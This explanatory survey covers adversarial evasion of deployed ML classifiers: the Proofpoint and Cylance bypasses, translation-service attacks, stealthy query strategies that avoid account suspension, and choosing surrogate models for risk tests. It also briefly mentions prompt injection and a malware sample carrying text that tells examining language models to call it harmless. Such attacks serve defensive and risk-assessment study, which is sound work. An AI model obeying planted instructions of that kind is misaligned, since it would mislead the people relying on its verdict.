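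In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of test matters. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it guessed the right label. The table gives accuracy under four attacks, with and without adversarial training.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Ordinary plus adversarial | Reinforcement | Reinforcement plus adversarial |
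|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 5% | 5% | 56% | 49% |
| Stronger gradient attack (APGD-CE) | 15% | 25% | 17% | 36% |
| Transfer from the ordinary model | 6% | 10% | 8% | 31% |
| Square Attack | 12% | 20% | 12% | 32% |

Plain reinforcement learning scored highest in the first row but did about as well as no defence in the other three. Zou and colleagues found that its gradients were smaller and kept changing direction, which made harmful changes harder to find but did not remove them. Combining it with adversarial training gave the best score in the other three rows. The tests don't all allow the same amount of change, so the numbers are comparable within a row but not between rows.

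Here the transfer test exposed a weakness that a white-box test had missed, but transfer tests can also miss weaknesses that other tests expose. Zimmer and Karame's classifier with the lowest learning rate kept 48% accuracy under transfer, but 500 queries reduced it to 13%. A developer who ran only the transfer test would have thought this classifier far safer than the default model, which did twice as well against queries. The 48% may also be too high, because all ten copies used default settings and an attacker who knew the target's learning rate could have trained copies to match.

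## Evidence from deployed systems

Most of the success rates so far come from models that researchers trained themselves, including the digit classifiers they built through MetaMind, Amazon and Google. A product in daily use is harder to attack because the attacker did not choose its training data, may have no convenient way to query it, and may lose access after too many suspicious inputs. Very few people have publicly reported probing such a product, copying it and using the copy to get altered inputs past it. Researchers carried out all the clear cases described here.

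MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is the main public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, still updates it and labels each case as either an "incident" or an "exercise", which is typically a test by researchers.

### Proofpoint and Cylance

The clearest example of an attack that combines probing, copying and modifying inputs is a 2019 exercise against Proofpoint's email filter. Researchers at the security company Silent Break Security discovered that the filter left its scores in the headers of the emails it processed. They sent many emails through it, collected the scores and trained a neural network to reproduce them. They used this copy to find which words made an email look safer or more suspicious, then wrote malicious emails that the real filter let through.

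Proofpoint did not sell its filter as a prediction service, but the researchers still had score access through the leaked scores. MITRE gives neither a success rate nor the number of emails for this case, so it shows that the sequence can work on a commercial filter, but not how reliably or with how much effort.

The same year, researchers at Skylight Cyber got malware past a detector made by the company Cylance without training a copy. They read Cylance's public talks and patent filings and studied the installed product, whose logs showed much of how it scored files. They found a second model that could overrule the main one, and it approved malware once they added text that gave the malware features of trusted files. The same text worked as a general bypass, so an attacker would not have needed to search for new text for each file.

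Skylight's researchers knew much more about the product than an attacker who sees only labels. The weakness they found was in how the product combined its two models. Making the main model more robust would not have helped, because the second model could still overrule it.

### Other cases in the catalogue

In 2020, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, collected translations from public machine translation services, trained their own model on them and used it to find sentences that the services would mistranslate. The altered sentences made Google Translate and Systran change chosen words, produce vulgar text or drop whole sentences. This test is closer to a real attack than the ones on digit classifiers because it targeted the companies' own products.

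Two security companies have reported tests on their own detectors. A team at Palo Alto Networks trained a stand-in for its malware-traffic detector on about 60 million examples, then altered malicious traffic until a model classified it as benign. MITRE's description does not make clear whether that model was the production system or the stand-in. Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of the company's malware models without seeing its parameters, and most of their altered files evaded detection. They concluded that knowing the features was enough for an attack, which fits Suciu and colleagues' finding that hiding features protected a malware detector better than hiding anything else.

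| Case | Who ran it | Queried the product | Trained a copy | Fooled the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint email filter, 2019 | Silent Break Security | Yes | Yes, from its scores | Yes |
| Cylance malware detector, 2019 | Skylight Cyber | Studied the installed product | No | Yes |
| Translation services, 2020 | University of California, Berkeley | Yes | Yes, from its translations | Yes |
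| Malware traffic detector, 2020 | Palo Alto Networks | Unclear | Yes, from separate data | Unclear |

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews many of the catalogue's cases and argues that some of them pose little practical risk. Its reasons include that an attack would not achieve a real attacker's goal, or that academics showed it was possible but it is unclear who else would want to do it. The second objection has some force against the translation attack but little against the Proofpoint case, since many criminals want to get malicious email past a filter.

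### How the catalogue records the steps

MITRE splits each case into steps and matches every step to a named technique. Training or obtaining a copy of the model is "Create Proxy AI Model", altering the input is "Craft Adversarial Data", and getting the altered input past the target is "Evade AI Model". Each technique is rated "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", where "realized" means that attackers have used it in real incidents. Cunningham (2026) describes a new filter that sorts techniques by this maturity rating.

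The July 2026 release rates creating a copy of the target model as "demonstrated", whether the attacker trains the copy on gathered data or on the target's outputs. It rates using a ready-made public model as the copy only as "feasible", even though this takes less work and no queries. The ratings therefore reflect which cases people have reported more than how difficult a technique is.

Between March 2025 and July 2026, MITRE added cases 22 to 27 and 42 to 67 to the catalogue, and none of these 32 descriptions contains the full sequence. Many concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for an AI assistant to follow. Others involve malicious software packages or stolen access.

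Two of the cases in the catalogue include one of the steps of a black-box attack. The catalogue lists Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese developers copied Claude as an incident, but the alleged aim was to build competing models, and the description mentions no altered inputs. In the other case, researchers at the company Skyld recovered image models from Google's Photos app for Android, and an attacker who did the same would not need to train a copy.

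In 2025, the security company Check Point found a malware prototype containing text instructing any language model that examined it to report that it was harmless. The text did not fool the models Check Point tested, and nothing in the description suggests that the malware's creator had probed or copied a detector first.

MITRE can list only incidents that someone has discovered and made public, so the lack of listed incidents is weak evidence that criminals never use copies of models. An attacker can train a copy and alter inputs on their own computer, out of the victim's sight. If one of those inputs succeeds, the victim may never notice, and a victim who does notice sees only the finished input, not the copy used to make it.

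### Cropped logos and wigs

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that most real attackers have easier options. In one of its three case studies, the researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 of them, about 2%, as adversarial. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring parts of an image, which anyone can do in a picture editor without a copy of the detector.

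However, the sample included only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed any page that fooled the detector into a confident "legitimate" verdict. A cropped logo is also much easier to recognise in a screenshot than a change of a few colour steps. The study is therefore good evidence that attackers use simple tricks, but weaker evidence that they use nothing more elaborate.

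In two fraud cases in MITRE's catalogue, the attackers did not need to make changes that a person would overlook, because no person was comparing the pictures closely. Two people in China bought photographs of faces, turned them into moving video and used it to pass a tax office's facial recognition check. The scheme brought in $77 million. In California, a man got past an automated identity check by wearing the same wig in his selfie as in the photograph on a forged driving licence. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims and received at least $3.4 million.

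The known poisoning incidents were also simple, and descriptions of them don't mention attackers building a copy of the model. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce abuse by sending it abusive messages. In 2020, someone uploaded many mutated versions of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, and several antivirus companies began to classify the files as ransomware even though most of them would not run.

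Researchers who study network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in computer traffic, have taken up the argument. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that attackers cannot see a deployed detector's gradients, outsiders usually cannot query it, and features of network traffic are hard to change separately because they depend on one another. Hidden gradients do not rule out transfer, since an attacker can compute gradients on a copy. The limits on queries and features are more serious obstacles.

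Criminals will probably rely on low-effort methods only as long as those methods work. If phishing detectors could recognise cropped and blurred logos, criminals would have more reason to copy the detectors. This is a prediction about incentives, which the 100 phishing pages cannot confirm or rule out.

Attackers could also adopt more systematic methods without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which tests transferred attacks on a malware detector in real use, acknowledges that an attacker might try random changes and keep the best one. Square Attack works in much the same way and often needs fewer than a hundred queries.

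### When one query costs more than another

A query that looks malicious can cost an attacker far more than one that looks harmless. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, use the example of someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a social network's filter. The network will accept holiday photographs all day, but it may suspend the account after a few forbidden pictures. They therefore measure an attack's cost as

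cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged.

Q_total is the number of queries, and c₀ is the base cost of each. Q_flagged is the number of queries the target labels as bad, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each, such as a share of the price of a new account.

Earlier label-only attacks keep the total number of queries, Q_total, low but ignore how many are flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues counted both total and flagged queries in attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. ImageNet has no forbidden class, so they treated a query as flagged whenever the network still gave the image's original label. The table shows the median number of queries needed to reach a fixed size of change to the image. OPT estimates how the distance to the decision boundary varies with direction, and RayS flips blocks of pixels between their highest and lowest permitted values.

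| Attack | Measure of change | All queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Euclidean | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | Euclidean | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| HopSkipJump | Euclidean | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | Max norm | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | Max norm | 328 | 244 | 74% |

At least half the queries in every attack would have counted as violations. A platform that suspends accounts after ten violations would stop even the RayS attack early on, unless the attacker had many accounts.

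Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of flagged queries by changing how the attacker searches for the boundary. Suppose the attacker wants to find the small filter's boundary between an accepted item at (0.5, 0.5) and the blocked item at (1.5, 0.5). Repeated halving tests a = 1, 1.25, 1.375 and 1.3125, and the filter flags the last two. If the attacker instead starts at the accepted item and raises a by 0.1 at a time, the filter accepts everything up to 1.2 and flags 1.3. This search takes eight queries instead of four, but only one is flagged.

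The trade-off between total queries and flagged queries becomes much larger in more precise searches. With 10,000 possible positions, repeatedly halving the range takes about 14 queries, and typically half of them are flagged. Moving one position at a time takes up to 10,000 queries but triggers only one flag. A compromise is to move in steps of 100 positions until the first flag, then search the last 100 positions one by one, which takes at most about 200 queries and triggers two flags.

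With changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, the stealthy version of RayS needed 103 to 181 flagged queries in three tests, less than half as many as the original, but it made two to three times as many queries in total. Under a Euclidean limit, avoiding each flagged query took many more extra queries. On ImageNet, for example, a stealthy version of HopSkipJump made more than 3,000 extra harmless queries for each flagged query it avoided.

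Debenedetti and colleagues also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. To reach a median change of 32 steps out of 255, the stealthy version took 311 queries, 79 of them flagged, and the original took 225, 172 of them flagged. By their formula, the stealthy version is cheaper once each flag adds a penalty of about the price of one ordinary query. The changes to the pictures were noticeable. The service charged the same for every query and did not penalize flagged ones, so the test measured how well the model resists attack, but not how well a platform with penalties would.

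They estimated the effect of penalties from Facebook's published rules, under which seven violations brought a one-day restriction. At seven flags per account, the stealthy version would need about 12 accounts to alter one picture, and the original about 25. They estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a harmless one on such platforms, but this figure is rough because platforms disclose little about how their filters work.

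*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) accepts that queries have unequal costs but points out that the stealthy attacks were not designed for arbitrary cost ratios. It adapts both the boundary search and the gradient estimate to the attacker's ratio.

An attacker who trains a copy on the target's answers also gets queries flagged, because the copy has to learn from forbidden examples as well as harmless ones. Debenedetti and colleagues did not measure how many flags this would take. If the target flagged half of the 6,400 queries in Papernot and colleagues' digit experiments, the attacker would need about 460 accounts at seven flags each. That many accounts would be enough for 38 direct attacks with stealthy RayS, so copying would make sense only for someone with many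 pictures to get past the target.

When flagged queries harm an attacker more than unflagged ones, it helps to start from a public model, because preparing a picture there triggers no flags. A picture that fails to transfer can still trigger one when the attacker submits it, but if one picture in five gets through, the attacker can expect four flags for each success, far fewer than 79. A transfer rate that looks poor in a research paper may therefore be good enough in practice, provided the attacker does not mind which picture succeeds.

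### Choosing copies for a risk test

An organisation can test how exposed its model is to transferred attacks by building copies of the model, developing attacks on them, and trying those attacks on the model itself. It cannot test every copy an attacker might use, so Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, suggest choosing some copies that closely resemble the model and some that do not. This makes the attacks less likely to exploit the same weaknesses.

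Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely two networks resemble each other by comparing their internal responses to the same inputs. For each network, the tester tabulates how similar the responses are for every pair of inputs. The tester then subtracts the averages and takes the cosine between the two tables, which is the CKA score. A score near 1 means the networks group the inputs in much the same way, and a score near 0 means their groupings have little in common.

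If M is the organisation's model and S a possible copy, the two groups are

similar copies: CKA(S, M) ≥ r₁,

dissimilar copies: CKA(S, M) ≤ r₂.

Cox and Bunzel suggest about 0.55 for r₁ and 0.35 for r₂. Most pairs of convolutional network designs score between 0.32 and 0.57, so these thresholds select copies near the two ends of that range.

1. It calculates the CKA score between its model and each candidate copy.
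2. It picks more than two copies, and preferably at least five, with at least one from each group.
3. It prepares altered inputs on every copy and counts how many fool its own model.
4. It uses regression to estimate the wider risk from these results.

Unlike the attacker, the organisation can compare the copies with the real model directly. It could also measure the cosine similarity between the copies' input gradients and the real model's, which predicted transfer well in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

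Cox and Bunzel report no experiments with their method and do not explain how the regression would work, so its accuracy is unknown. They also say that complete coverage is infeasible because nobody can map all the harmful inputs that two models share.

Attacks can transfer between networks with a low CKA score, because networks that represent their inputs differently can still share weaknesses. CKA also gives the same score in both directions, so it cannot capture the difference between transfer from robust to standard models and transfer the other way. An organisation that tested only standard copies could therefore underestimate its risk, even if those copies covered a wide range of CKA scores.

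The results apply only to the copies, attack methods and size of change tested. If none of 1,000 images altered using one copy fools the model, the true success rate for that copy and method is probably below 0.3%. The organisation would have to repeat the test after retraining its model. Because an attacker can look for a better copy, the highest success rate among the tested copies is a safer estimate of the risk than the average.

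A transfer rate also doesn't measure how likely anyone is to attempt the attack or how much damage a successful one would do. With so few public cases, an organisation has little data for estimating how likely an attempt is. It can at least check whether an attacker has an easier method, such as cropping a logo, using a leaked score or exploiting a second model that overrules the first.
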